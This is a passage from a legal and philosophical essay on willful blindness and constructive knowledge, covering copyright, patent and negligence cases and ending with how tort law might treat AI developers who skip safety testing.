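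The Lords sided with the owners. Lord Scott explained that blind-eye knowledge requires a suspicion that the relevant facts exist and a deliberate decision to avoid confirming them. The suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". He reasoned that if a vague or speculative suspicion were enough, courts would treat gross negligence as knowledge. The owners might have been very careless about training their crews, but that did not show they suspected this master of incompetence and chose not to check.

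Lord Scott did not require a "high probability", and it is unclear whether a firmly grounded suspicion amounts to one. His test puts more weight on what the suspicion is about. An owner who worries that "our safety standards have slipped" has no blind-eye knowledge of any particular defect, even if the worry is justified. Sham would probably have failed the English test as well as the American one, because any suspicion the jury inferred concerned a particular company's rights in a particular fryer.

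### When even knowledge is not enough

All these rules help a plaintiff who must prove knowledge, but they are much less useful to one who must prove intent, as the US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) shows.

Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used to pirate music. Cox said its system of warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 percent of the identified infringement. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

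Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that for more than fifty years, federal appeals courts had held people liable if they knew about someone else's infringement and materially contributed to it. Under that standard, a company that deliberately avoided knowing about infringement was an obvious target. But on March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. The copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning that the service has no other substantial use. Cox had done neither, so it won despite all the notices.

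Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion does not discuss *Global-Tech* or willful blindness. But if proven knowledge does not make a provider liable, it seems that a substitute for knowledge cannot either. A provider that deletes the notices unread would then be no worse off than one that reads them all and does nothing.

Deliberate avoidance may still help prove intent. In *Grokster*, a 2005 decision that Thomas relied on, the Court considered it relevant that two makers of file-sharing software declined to filter out pirated files. But the companies had also courted users of an earlier piracy service and built their business on heavy use of the software, and the Court said that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough without other evidence of intent.

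Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new rule. She wrote that it would let a provider safely sell a connection to a customer who announces that a competitor has just cut him off for years of piracy. She would have let copyright owners argue that a provider had aided and abetted infringement. Aiding and abetting also requires intent, but she thought courts could sometimes infer it from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. She would not have inferred intent in this case because Cox did not know who was using each connection. Her approach might still leave little room for willful blindness, because the tort rule she cited requires substantial certainty about the consequences, which seems to require more than believing they are highly probable.

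Ten weeks later, the Court decided another case about inducing patent infringement. Amarin sells a brand-name heart drug and holds patents on using it to reduce cardiovascular risk. Hikma sold a generic version with a label that left out the patented use, but doctors prescribed the generic for that use. Noonan (2026) reports that the Court treated it as undisputed that the doctors had infringed and that Hikma had the necessary knowledge and intent. Amarin still lost because, according to the Fed Circuit Blog (2026), the unanimous Court required active encouragement of infringement and held that Amarin could not rely on omissions or inaction. So even under section 271(b), where the *Global-Tech* test applies, willful blindness only helps to prove knowledge. Pentalpha would have struggled to use a defense like Hikma's, since it had made the fryers for Sunbeam to sell in America.

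### How lawyers and judges have read *Cox*

Internet providers have benefited most from *Cox* so far. Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reports that the record labels dropped their lawsuits against Verizon and Altice within weeks of the ruling. RCN, another provider, later told a New Jersey court that it was the only one still facing such a case and asked the judge to dismiss it.

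Companies that do more than provide access have had less success. A law firm's review, Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), describes two early rulings from California. In one, writers accused the chipmaker Nvidia of giving customers scripts to download a dataset containing pirated books. The judge let the claim proceed because the scripts, unlike Nvidia's wider software toolkit, plausibly had no lawful use. In the other, a photographer's company said Twitter, now X, had ignored more than 100 notices it sent about specific images. The judge let that claim proceed too, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Both judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so neither ruling decides who should win.

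Frankfurt Kurnit infers from the Twitter ruling that *Cox* does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement, but this seems doubtful. A company that ignores a hundred notices has been told about the infringement, so it is failing to act rather than being blind, and the Supreme Court said that knowledge combined with inaction is not enough for liability. A better reason to treat Twitter differently may be that it hosts the images and can take them down, while an access provider has nothing to remove. But Thomas's two ways to prove intent do not obviously allow for that distinction, and higher courts may not accept it.

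Courts also disagree in trademark law, where suppliers can be liable if they continue to serve someone they know "or have reason to know" is infringing. Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* that courts broadly agree that a business cannot escape this rule by deliberately ignoring specific infringements. Some also expect the business to look for them. In a 2019 case about counterfeit eyewear in a shopping mall, an appeals court accepted far less than *Global-Tech* requires. It thought jurors could reasonably expect the landlords to make a quick visual check of 130 booths once the brand's owner had warned them that unnamed tenants might be selling fakes.

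Bernstein and colleagues expect *Cox* to prompt challenges to this trademark rule, because the Supreme Court has said that contributory liability should be harder to prove for trademarks than for copyrights. In July 2026 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., dismissed a trademark claim against a commercial landlord without deciding whether *Cox* applied, but added that the claim would not have come close to meeting the *Cox* standard.

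### Why an ordinary negligence plaintiff needs less

The Supreme Court addressed willful blindness in Global-Tech v. SEB only because inducing patent infringement requires knowledge. An ordinary negligence claim does not require knowledge, so the plaintiff does not need to prove willful blindness as a substitute.

Suppose Pentalpha had copied the ring in SEB's fryer badly, and the housing of one fryer overheated and burned a cook. She could win compensation by showing that a reasonable manufacturer would have tested the fryer and fixed the fault, and that this would have prevented the burn. She would not have to prove that Sham thought overheating highly probable, or that he had kept the engineers from telling him about it. Carelessness alone was not enough to make Pentalpha liable for inducing infringement.

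If she could prove that Sham had suspected the fault and canceled a test to avoid confirming it, her case would be stronger and she might win punitive damages. She would not need that proof to recover her medical bills.

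## The view that willful blindness is not knowledge

Anthony Kennedy dissented in *Jewell* and again, thirty-five years later, in *Global-Tech*, objecting that judges had changed what the prosecution and the patent holder had to prove. He still thought a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell of smuggling marijuana, and that a jury could perhaps have found that Pentalpha knew it was infringing SEB's patent.

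### Kennedy's two dissents

In his Ninth Circuit dissent, Kennedy discussed a classic example of willful blindness, an innkeeper who believes that people are gambling in his back room and arranges never to go in. Kennedy thought such examples put too much weight on eyesight. People also learn things by hearing them or working them out, so the innkeeper may already know about the gambling. If he does, a jury can find that he knew without any special doctrine.

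Some people who avoid learning the truth really do not know it. Kennedy argued that when a statute requires knowledge, a court may not substitute another state of mind, "even if the court deems that both are equally blameworthy". Congress had written "knowingly or intentionally" into the drug laws, and judges have no power to enlarge the crimes that Congress defines. Robbins (1990) makes the same objection in *The Ostrich Instruction*.

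Judge Browning replied for the majority that this begs the question. If "knowingly" already covers a driver who is aware of a high probability and avoids confirming it, the court has not substituted anything. Kennedy partly agreed. He approved of the *Model Penal Code*'s version because he read it as a definition of knowledge, not a replacement for it. He objected to the jury instruction because it stated neither part of that definition and let jurors convict a man who was "not actually aware" of the drugs. He pointed out that a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico might deliberately avoid finding out what is inside and still be completely innocent.

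The U.S. Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech* requires a high probability but omits the exception for contrary belief. Kennedy objected that the test could therefore cover someone who, like the traveler who trusted his brother, weighs the odds and still concludes that nothing is wrong. He also complained that the majority seemed to endorse the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge, without having heard from criminal defense lawyers.

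### The diamond and the suitcases

Kennedy cited *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), a law review article by two philosophers, Husak and Callender. They imagine two men, Smith and Jones, who each have a gem that they correctly believe is a diamond. Smith's gem looks and feels like one, but he cannot find a jeweler to check it. Jones has the same evidence. He also has a ruby, and he knows that only a diamond would scratch it, but he doesn't test his gem on it because he would rather not know. If Smith does not know that his gem is a diamond, Jones does not know that his is one either, because refusing a test gives him no further evidence.

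This seems right, but it is compatible with Kennedy's point about juries, because avoidance can be evidence of knowledge without being a kind of knowledge. Other people can infer from Jones's refusal that he probably suspects what the test would show. *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews experiments in which people judged that someone who chose ignorance knew more about a crime than someone who was ignorant by accident.

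Husak and Callender agree that many willfully blind people do know. A courier who overhears the smugglers talking may have enough evidence to know what is in the suitcase without opening it. Other couriers are much further from knowledge. Suppose a stranger offers two tourists $100 each to take a suitcase to America. He won't say what the suitcases contain, but he assures the tourists that one is empty. Each tourist then has at most an even chance of carrying drugs. If there are three tourists and two of the three suitcases are empty, each tourist can think that his own is probably harmless.

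Husak and Callender would still call all of these tourists willfully blind. On their account, a person is willfully blind if he has a well-founded suspicion, could check it by quick and ordinary means, and doesn't check because he wants an excuse in case he is caught. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, agrees that a 30 or 40 percent chance can be enough. But the lower the probability, the stranger it is to say the person "almost" knew. A tourist who thinks his suitcase probably contains no drugs does not, in any ordinary sense, know that it does, so the only reason left to treat him as if he knew is that he is just as much to blame.

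### Is chosen ignorance as bad as knowledge?

Courts have asserted this equal culpability thesis far more often than they have argued for it. Husak and Callender found only one explicit attempt to defend it, by the criminal law scholars Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce, who wrote that no honest person would avoid the truth for fear of learning that his plans were illegal. That shows willfully blind people are dishonest, but some dishonest people are worse than others. Husak and Callender expected some willfully blind people to be less culpable than those who know, some equally culpable and some more culpable.

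They suspected that a great many willfully blind people are less culpable than people who know, because those who manage to stay ignorant usually have minor roles. A courier can avoid knowing what is in a suitcase, but the person who organizes the shipment hardly can. This is true, but the comparison should be between people with the same role. A courier who looks inside and carries on has an equally minor role, and the question is whether he is worse than one who never looks.

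In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), Sarch rightly compares two people who commit the same crime and differ only in that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is willfully blind to it. He argues that even then, the willfully blind person is not always as culpable as the one who knows.

A willfully blind person is less sure than a person who knows, which makes it difficult to treat the two as equally culpable. Simons compares a courier who is almost certain that a package contains drugs with one who puts the chance at 20 percent. Other things being equal, the first is more culpable, because he was willing to go ahead at a much higher risk. For a less certain courier to be as blameworthy as a knowing one, something else about his conduct must make up the difference. Simons therefore describes willful blindness as "recklessness plus".

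Sarch argues that the extra blame comes from breaking a duty to find out. According to Webster's summary in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, Sarch holds that a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one, other things being equal, if the failure to make reasonable inquiries was itself culpable enough. Sarch gives the example of a car company's chief executive who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the subject again.

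Simons recounts another of Sarch's examples, in which a drug manufacturer decides not to study a possible danger to a few patients because the delay would keep the drug from many who need it now. That decision may be wrong, but it is nearly justified. The manufacturer is not as bad as one that sells the drug knowing it will seriously harm a few patients, while the car executive has no comparable justification.

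### The lawyer who would rather not know

Some people have professional reasons for not knowing. *Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) describes how criminal defense lawyers try to preserve deniability when they interview clients. They rarely ask, "Did you do it?" Instead, they ask what evidence the police might have and who the witnesses are, and they cut off a client who seems too eager to confess.

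Suppose the client later testifies falsely that he was not the shooter. Kennedy asked in *Global-Tech* whether a lawyer who avoided learning the truth is as bad as one who knowingly arranges perjury. He thought the answer was not obvious and that legislators should decide the question.

The lawyer seems to meet all of Husak and Callender's conditions, including the motive. She has good reason to be suspicious and could simply ask, but she avoids asking so that she can say she did not know. Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, thinks this counts against their account. She argues that the lawyer is justified in staying ignorant, as is a pain doctor who suspects that a patient may be lying about her pain. On her view, chosen ignorance is culpable only if the choice to remain ignorant was not justified, and a drug courier has no such justification.

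One reason to agree with Hellman is that a defendant who had to persuade his own lawyer before he could testify would in effect face two trials. Her test also seems easier to apply here than a test of motive. The lawyer wants deniability to protect herself, but she also needs it to present her client's story, and it may be impossible to tell which is her real reason. Hellman's approach would probably also protect the man who does not want to search his mother's suitcase, whom the *Heredia* majority left without a legal defense.

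Being a lawyer is not always a justification, however. In a 1980 case that Luban (2009) describes, two businessmen used a law firm to close hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fraudulent loans, using forged leases as collateral. The firm suspected nothing. If its partners had become suspicious and stopped reading the leases, they could hardly have appealed to the rights of the accused, because nobody has a right to a lawyer's help in borrowing against forged documents.

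### The person who would have stopped

Suppose a shopkeeper buys cheap phones from her cousin and starts to suspect that he steals them. She could find out by checking the serial numbers, but she doesn't, because she would feel bound to stop selling the phones if they were stolen, and she needs the money. Another shopkeeper checks, learns that his phones are stolen, and keeps selling them.

The first shopkeeper has no good justification for her ignorance, and her motive is as selfish as his. Yet he sells phones that he knows are stolen, which she would refuse to do. Simons mentions a counterfactual test as one rationale for treating willful blindness like knowledge: the willfully blind person would most likely have gone ahead even with full knowledge. That may well be true of Jewell, but it isn't true of the first shopkeeper.

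She deserves little credit for a scruple she takes care never to apply, and it does not help the phones' owners. This shows that she is seriously at fault, but not that she is as bad as the other shopkeeper. Her case is also awkward for Sarch's comparison with someone who is just like her except that they know the phones are stolen and sell them anyway. She would have stopped if she had known, so that person would seem to need a different character as well as more knowledge.

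In practice, a court could seldom use this test with confidence, since nearly every defendant can claim that they would have stopped. But ordinary people seem to apply something like it. In one of the experiments that Kirfel and colleagues review, participants judged a chief executive who had launched a harmful product without knowing about the harm. If he had chosen not to know, they thought it more likely that he would have launched the product even if he had known. When the researchers specified what he would have done, whether his ignorance was deliberate had less effect on how much participants blamed him. Across the studies, people generally blame the willfully ignorant more than those who are ignorant by accident, but less than those who know. This does not prove that the equal culpability thesis is false, but its defenders cannot simply appeal to common sense.

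### What people do when they can avoid knowing

Economists have tested how people behave when they can avoid learning whether their choices hurt someone else. In a typical experiment, one participant, the dictator, chooses between two options that affect both their own pay and another person's. Suppose option A pays the dictator $6 and option B pays $5. The other person gets $1 from A and $5 from B, or the reverse, depending on an earlier coin toss. The dictator can click a button for free to see which, or choose without looking. A dictator who takes the $6 without looking can hope that the other person got $5.

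Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, found that people were significantly less generous when they could leave the consequences of their choice uncertain. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They report that 40 percent of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained, and that altruistic behavior fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result.

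From these two numbers we can roughly estimate how many people resemble the first shopkeeper. If the whole drop came from the participants who stayed ignorant, about two in five of them would have been generous had they known (15.6 is 39 percent of 40). The other three in five would have made the same choice either way. The calculation is crude, and these people were risking a few dollars of a stranger's money, not committing crimes. But it suggests that neither type is rare, which fits Husak and Callender's guess that willfully blind people vary a lot in how blameworthy they are.

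Much of this ignorance is also passive. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Grossman (2014) varied what the dictators had to do. When they had to click to learn the consequences, 45 percent remained ignorant. That fell to 25 percent when they had to click either way, and to 3 percent when they had to click to stay ignorant. Those 3 percent come closest to the "deliberate actions" that *Global-Tech* requires. Many of the others seem to have been content with ignorance as long as they did not have to ask for it. If people outside the laboratory behave similarly, a rule that requires active avoidance will miss most of those who benefit from not knowing.

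### Punishing the failure to check

Husak and Callender would object to convicting willfully blind people of a crime that requires knowledge even if all of them were as culpable as people who know. Many theorists think a gunman who misses is as blameworthy as one who kills, because they differ only in luck, but no court may convict the one who misses of murder. Husak and Callender think it is the same mistake to punish people because their state of mind is as bad as the one in the statute. It conflicts with the principle of legality, which forbids punishing people for something the law has not made a crime. They were especially worried about drug cases, where judges might stretch the word "knowingly" to fight a war on drugs.

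A legislature can answer this objection by changing the statute. It could require only recklessness, but Husak and Callender feared that this would threaten honest importers who bring legal goods from drug-producing countries and realize that someone might have hidden drugs among them. It could also name willful blindness in the statute, as Congress did in a 1988 law on the forfeiture of vehicles used in drug offenses. Sarch thinks such legislation can be legitimate, but only for willfully blind people whose culpability matches, in type and degree, the culpability the legislature was targeting when it required knowledge.

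Husak and Callender prefer a new, less serious offense. Willfully blind people would have a duty to take reasonable steps to check their suspicions, and the state would punish them for failing to check, not for possessing drugs. They could be guilty even if the suitcase was empty.

This describes what such people did wrong more accurately than a conviction for knowing possession does, but it would still partly reward staying ignorant. If knowing possession carried five years in prison and failing to check carried one, a courier could still avoid four years by not looking. It is also unclear how thorough the check must be. Husak and Callender say only that "perhaps" Jewell, who had already looked over the car, should have searched for a secret compartment too.

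Simons is less hostile to the existing doctrine, which he considers justifiable in principle. But he recommends that courts narrow it substantially or, better, stop using it until research shows that they can apply it accurately and fairly.

### Which objections apply outside criminal law

Kennedy's argument about the legislature's choice of words also applies to any civil statute that requires knowledge and does not mention willful blindness. It does not apply to the False Claims Act, which mentions deliberate ignorance, or to ordinary negligence cases, where the plaintiff does not have to prove knowledge.

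The equal culpability debate matters less when nobody is being punished. Dissenting in *Global-Tech*, Kennedy argued that even if equal blame justified the doctrine in criminal law, it would not justify it in patent law, whose constitutional purpose is to promote progress, not to give wrongdoers what they deserve. The majority answered in a footnote that it could not see why progress required protecting companies that encourage infringement and take deliberate steps to remain ignorant of patents that very probably exist.

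The majority's argument seems stronger. If the law's purpose is to produce good results, courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge when doing so makes people behave better, even if the two are not equally bad. The experiments give some reason to worry about letting people benefit from ignorance. Kennedy could have replied that too broad a rule might discourage companies from selling useful products for fear of patent liability, but neither side offered evidence about that. Punitive damages are meant to punish, so for them it still matters whether a person who avoided the truth was as bad as one who knew it.

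Hellman's question of whether the ignorance was justified also matters in civil cases. A patient injured by the drug in Sarch's example could sue for compensation without showing that the manufacturer was as culpable as one that knew of the danger. But the manufacturer could argue that waiting for the study would have harmed more patients than it protected, and a jury would have to decide whether it was reasonable to go ahead without the study.

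## The negligence view that a person is held to what a reasonable inquiry would reveal

A negligence plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant suspected a danger or avoided learning about it, because reasonable care sometimes includes finding things out. If a careful drug manufacturer would have run a study, and the study would have revealed a danger, the court treats a manufacturer that ran no study as though it had seen the results. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, and they call the obligation to look a duty of inquiry.

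In negligence, the defendant's reasons for not looking matter much less than in criminal law. A founder who doesn't run a safety test that a reasonable developer would have run has breached the duty of care, whether they wanted deniability, wanted to save time, or never thought of it.

Judges are less forgiving of ignorance in civil cases than in criminal ones because a negligence suit mainly decides who pays for an injury that has already happened. A driver who never thinks about her brakes hurts people just as badly as one who worries about them. If only people who had suspected a danger had to pay, people could also avoid paying by never thinking about dangers. The drawback is that people sometimes have to pay for missing something that honestly never crossed their minds, so it matters a lot how much inquiry courts consider reasonable.

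### A wheel, a radio and asbestos dust

Donald MacPherson's Buick was moving at eight miles an hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed, throwing him out. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier. According to the dissenting judge, that supplier had sold Buick 80,000 wheels before the accident, and none had turned out to be made of bad wood. Buick had not tested the wheels itself. MacPherson claimed that a reasonable inspection would have found the defect, not that Buick knew about it.

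New York's highest court ruled for MacPherson in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints. The case is famous mainly because it let him sue a manufacturer he had not bought the car from directly. But Judge Benjamin Cardozo also held that Buick could not sell a finished car without putting its parts through "ordinary and simple tests". The trial judge had similarly told the jury that Buick was chargeable with knowing whatever reasonable inspection and testing would have revealed.

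Under the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness, Buick would have won easily, because nobody with that record of good wheels would think a defect highly probable. Cardozo's statement that more probable dangers call for more caution does not help Buick, because he was referring to the chance that a bad wheel would injure someone, and he thought such an injury almost certain in a car built to go fifty miles an hour. The chance that a wheel is bad should surely count too. If testing had been very expensive, 80,000 good wheels would have been a decent argument for skipping it.

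Buick knew that a weak wheel would hurt someone and that its customers would not test the wheels themselves. Cardozo considered this general knowledge enough to create a duty to look for the particular defect.

The tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter, around midnight in fair weather. The next day a gale blew up, and each tug lost a barge off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but the masters had not heard them because their radios were out of order. The radios belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor maintained them.

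In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable because a decent radio cost little and could warn their masters of storms they could not learn about in any other way. Only one line equipped its tugs with radios, but Hand did not accept this as an excuse. He conceded that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

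Lawyers often and correctly cite *The T.J. Hooper* as the case in which an industry's custom was no defense, although Hand had no firm custom to overrule. Some tugs had radios and others did not, and he thought a court could then simply say that the more careful operators were right.

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 until the lung disease asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his coworkers believed it dissolved in the lungs. The manufacturers never warned them. When he sued, the companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968.

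In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit upheld the jury's verdict for Borel. A medical expert testified that dozens of articles about asbestos and health had appeared before 1935, and the defendants' own expert agreed that the disease was common knowledge in the 1930s. The court held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". An expert keeps up with the science, so the companies could not use their failure to read it as an excuse. They also had to test their own products as thoroughly as the danger warranted, without waiting for others to identify a problem. None of them had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers, or checked whether the workers' exposure exceeded the limits that a body of industrial hygienists had suggested since 1947.

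The manufacturers had one reassuring study, from 1945, in which researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis, and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years or more to appear. An expert reading the study should have noticed that most of the workers had been examined too early. A 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of asbestos in almost half of them, and lung abnormalities in more than 90 percent of those with over forty years' experience.

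The court in *Borel* upheld a verdict based on strict liability, which usually does not depend on fault. But it explained that strict liability and negligence are essentially similar when the complaint is a missing warning, because a seller must warn only of dangers that it could reasonably have foreseen.

### What testing would have revealed

The law expects people to know some things without making any inquiry. A comment to section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts requires a reasonable person to know the habits of people and animals, and how natural forces normally behave in the area. Someone who lights a bonfire in dry grass cannot use as an excuse that he did not know wind spreads fire. Section 290, to which the comment refers, limits this requirement to matters of common knowledge.

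The Restatement (Third) goes further for manufacturers and charges them with knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. Massachusetts's highest court followed it in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998). Florence Vassallo had received silicone breast implants in 1977, and surgeons later found that one had ruptured and that her chest muscles were permanently scarred. Their manufacturer, Heyer-Schulte, had received 129 complaints about ruptured implants in 1976 alone. It had run few animal studies and no clinical ones. Its silicone gel passed seven-day and thirty-day toxicity tests but failed a ninety-day test. The company kept using the gel, and there was no evidence in the record that it ever repeated the longer test.

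The trial judge, who decided a separate claim under the state's consumer protection law, did not think this conduct was knowing or willful, but the jury's finding of negligence still stood after the appeal.

The court also changed the state's rule on product warnings. Manufacturers would no longer be liable, under the warranty the law implies in a sale, for failing to warn of risks they could not reasonably have foreseen or discovered by reasonable testing before the sale. A company that runs no tests is still liable for failing to warn of risks that reasonable testing would have revealed. The court measures foreseeability by what an expert in the field would know, and a manufacturer that discovers a risk after the sale must warn people about it.

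Courts have most readily faulted manufacturers that did almost no testing. *Avoiding product liability claims*, an article for defense lawyers, describes a California case about plastic tubing that kinked during use in a heart catheter. The manufacturer had not tested the thickness, uniformity or strength of the tubing's walls. The court thought the manufacturer should have recognized the danger of carelessly made tubing, since it intended the tubing for use inside the body.

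California applies a slightly different test to strict liability claims over missing warnings. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the state's supreme court let manufacturers defend themselves with evidence that the risk could not have been discovered with the science of the time. This test can be stricter than negligence, because a risk may be scientifically discoverable even if no reasonable company would have looked for it.

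### Whether to look, and what looking would have shown

To treat someone as knowing a fact, a court must decide that the person should have inquired and that the inquiry would have revealed the fact. These are separate questions, and a plaintiff can prove one without proving the other.

The Montana landlord won because she had no duty to ask about her tenants' dogs, although asking would have revealed the first bite. A defendant who does have a duty to inquire can also avoid liability if the inquiry would not have prevented the harm. If the forecasts before the 1928 gale had been for calm seas, the tugs' owner would have been just as careless about the radios, but working radios would not have saved the barges. That carelessness would therefore not have made the owner liable for losing them.

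Once Hand had decided that the tugs should have had radios, he considered what their masters would have heard. The evening forecast predicted easterly winds becoming "fresh to strong", well short of a gale. But four other tows had already taken shelter at the breakwater that afternoon, and a milder morning forecast had influenced at least some of their masters. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have gone in too if he had heard the evening forecast. The *Hooper*'s master said the same, but Hand gave this less weight because the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning".

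Hand also asked what prudent masters would have done with the forecast, not just what these two would have done. Otherwise, a defendant might argue that he would have ignored the warning anyway, using one piece of carelessness to excuse another.

Hindsight makes the first question harder to answer fairly. After an accident, everyone knows what the inquiry would have found, which can make the failure to inquire look less reasonable than it was. Whether a radio is worth buying depends on all the voyages on which it might help, not just the one that ended badly. Similarly, a court should judge a decision not to test by what a reasonable company could have known beforehand. The second question depends on evidence. Hand had that evidence because the forecasts existed whether or not the tugs received them, but an AI evaluation that nobody runs produces no result for a court to look up.

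### Would a court expect an AI developer to test?

American courts have only begun to hear tort cases about general-purpose AI models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for these cases because it is flexible enough for models with so many uses.

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a company that releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people could misuse it and without effective safeguards. Someone then uses the model to create a computer worm that does millions of dollars in damage. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing law. The company could object that it did not foresee the crime, but this is not very convincing, because AI companies have themselves acknowledged that criminals might misuse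 their models. It may have a stronger defense in some states, where courts have refused to hold gun manufacturers liable even for foreseeable misuse and might treat AI the same way.

If a court accepts such a claim, it will need to decide how much testing was reasonable. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that the ordinary standard would be the same for an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert building AI models. Neither could plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but they would not have to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice.

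But Choi also suggests a different standard may suit AI better. Courts usually judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and a practitioner who follows a recognized minority approach is not negligent just because most colleagues disagree. Choi thinks AI methods may change too fast, and vary too much between companies and uses, for judges to settle on one reasonable practice.

Deferring to custom would weaken the rule from *The T.J. Hooper*. If every developer neglected the same cheap and useful test, each could cite the others' neglect as a defense, although Choi would still allow liability for obviously unacceptable practices. The argument for deference is reasonable when experts disagree about how to test a model, but much weaker when a company releases a powerful model without any test for dangerous abilities. The Singapore Consensus calls such evaluations almost ubiquitous,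 so that company would probably lose under either standard. The founder who built a scheduling tool for clinics has a better defense, because it is far from clear that careful developers of such tools test them for hacking.

### The European defense for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products newly put on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

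The manufacturer has a defense if it can prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period starts when the product goes on the market and lasts as long as the manufacturer controls it, which could be a long time for a developer that keeps updating a model. In the Directive's preamble, "objective" means the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the particular manufacturer knew, so it makes no difference whether the manufacturer was willfully blind, careless or innocent.

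An American negligence court first asks whether it was reasonable to expect the inquiry. The European defense depends mostly on whether discovery was possible. Suppose a university group publishes a method for exposing a dangerous tendency in language models, and no company has adopted it yet. On Choi's account, an American developer could argue that reasonable developers do not have to use such new research. In Europe, the same developer would probably lose the defense because the method was publicly available. A small company could not argue that it lacked the staff to read the research.

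The knowledge a producer is expected to have has some limit. The previous directive, from 1985, had a similar defense, and the European Court of Justice held in 1997 that the relevant knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on sale. The court's adviser had contrasted an American study in an international journal with one by a researcher in Manchuria, published only in a local Chinese-language journal.

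That case was about Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, whose test is what a producer of the same kind of product might be expected to have discovered. The test sounds closer to negligence, and the European Commission complained that it was too lenient. The court rejected the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British judges would read the Act more leniently than the directive allowed.

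The European rule is more generous to victims in some ways but not all. For example, it does not cover purely financial losses or free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

### When a test is worth running

In 1947, in another case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand reduced reasonable care to a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution's burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Few juries do this arithmetic, but the formula helps show how a duty to test differs from a duty to take other precautions.

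Suppose a company is about to release an AI model. A reasonable developer would think the model had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm to other people. A safeguard would cost $30 million and prevent 80 percent of that harm. The company could first run a $2 million test, which would raise a false alarm for 10 percent of safe models. A founder who cancels the test is not willfully blind, whatever the motive, because a 5 percent chance of danger is too low.

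Without a test, the safeguard prevents an expected $40 million of harm (5 percent of $800 million). It costs $30 million, so installing it has an expected net benefit of $10 million.

Now suppose the test catches 60 percent of dangerous models. In a group of a thousand models like this one, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 30 of them along with 95 of the 950 safe ones. The company installs the safeguard only on those 125 models, which lowers the average cost of safeguards to $3.75 million per model. The table shows the averages for each policy, in millions of dollars.

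| Policy | Harm averted | Cost of tests and safeguards | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguard without a test | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Test that catches 60%, then safeguard if it raises an alarm | 24 | 5.75 | 18.25 |
| Test that catches 5%, then safeguard if it raises an alarm | 2 | 4.925 | −2.925 |

A good test is worth running because it saves the company from installing an expensive safeguard on hundreds of safe models. A company that skipped both would have been careless on both counts.

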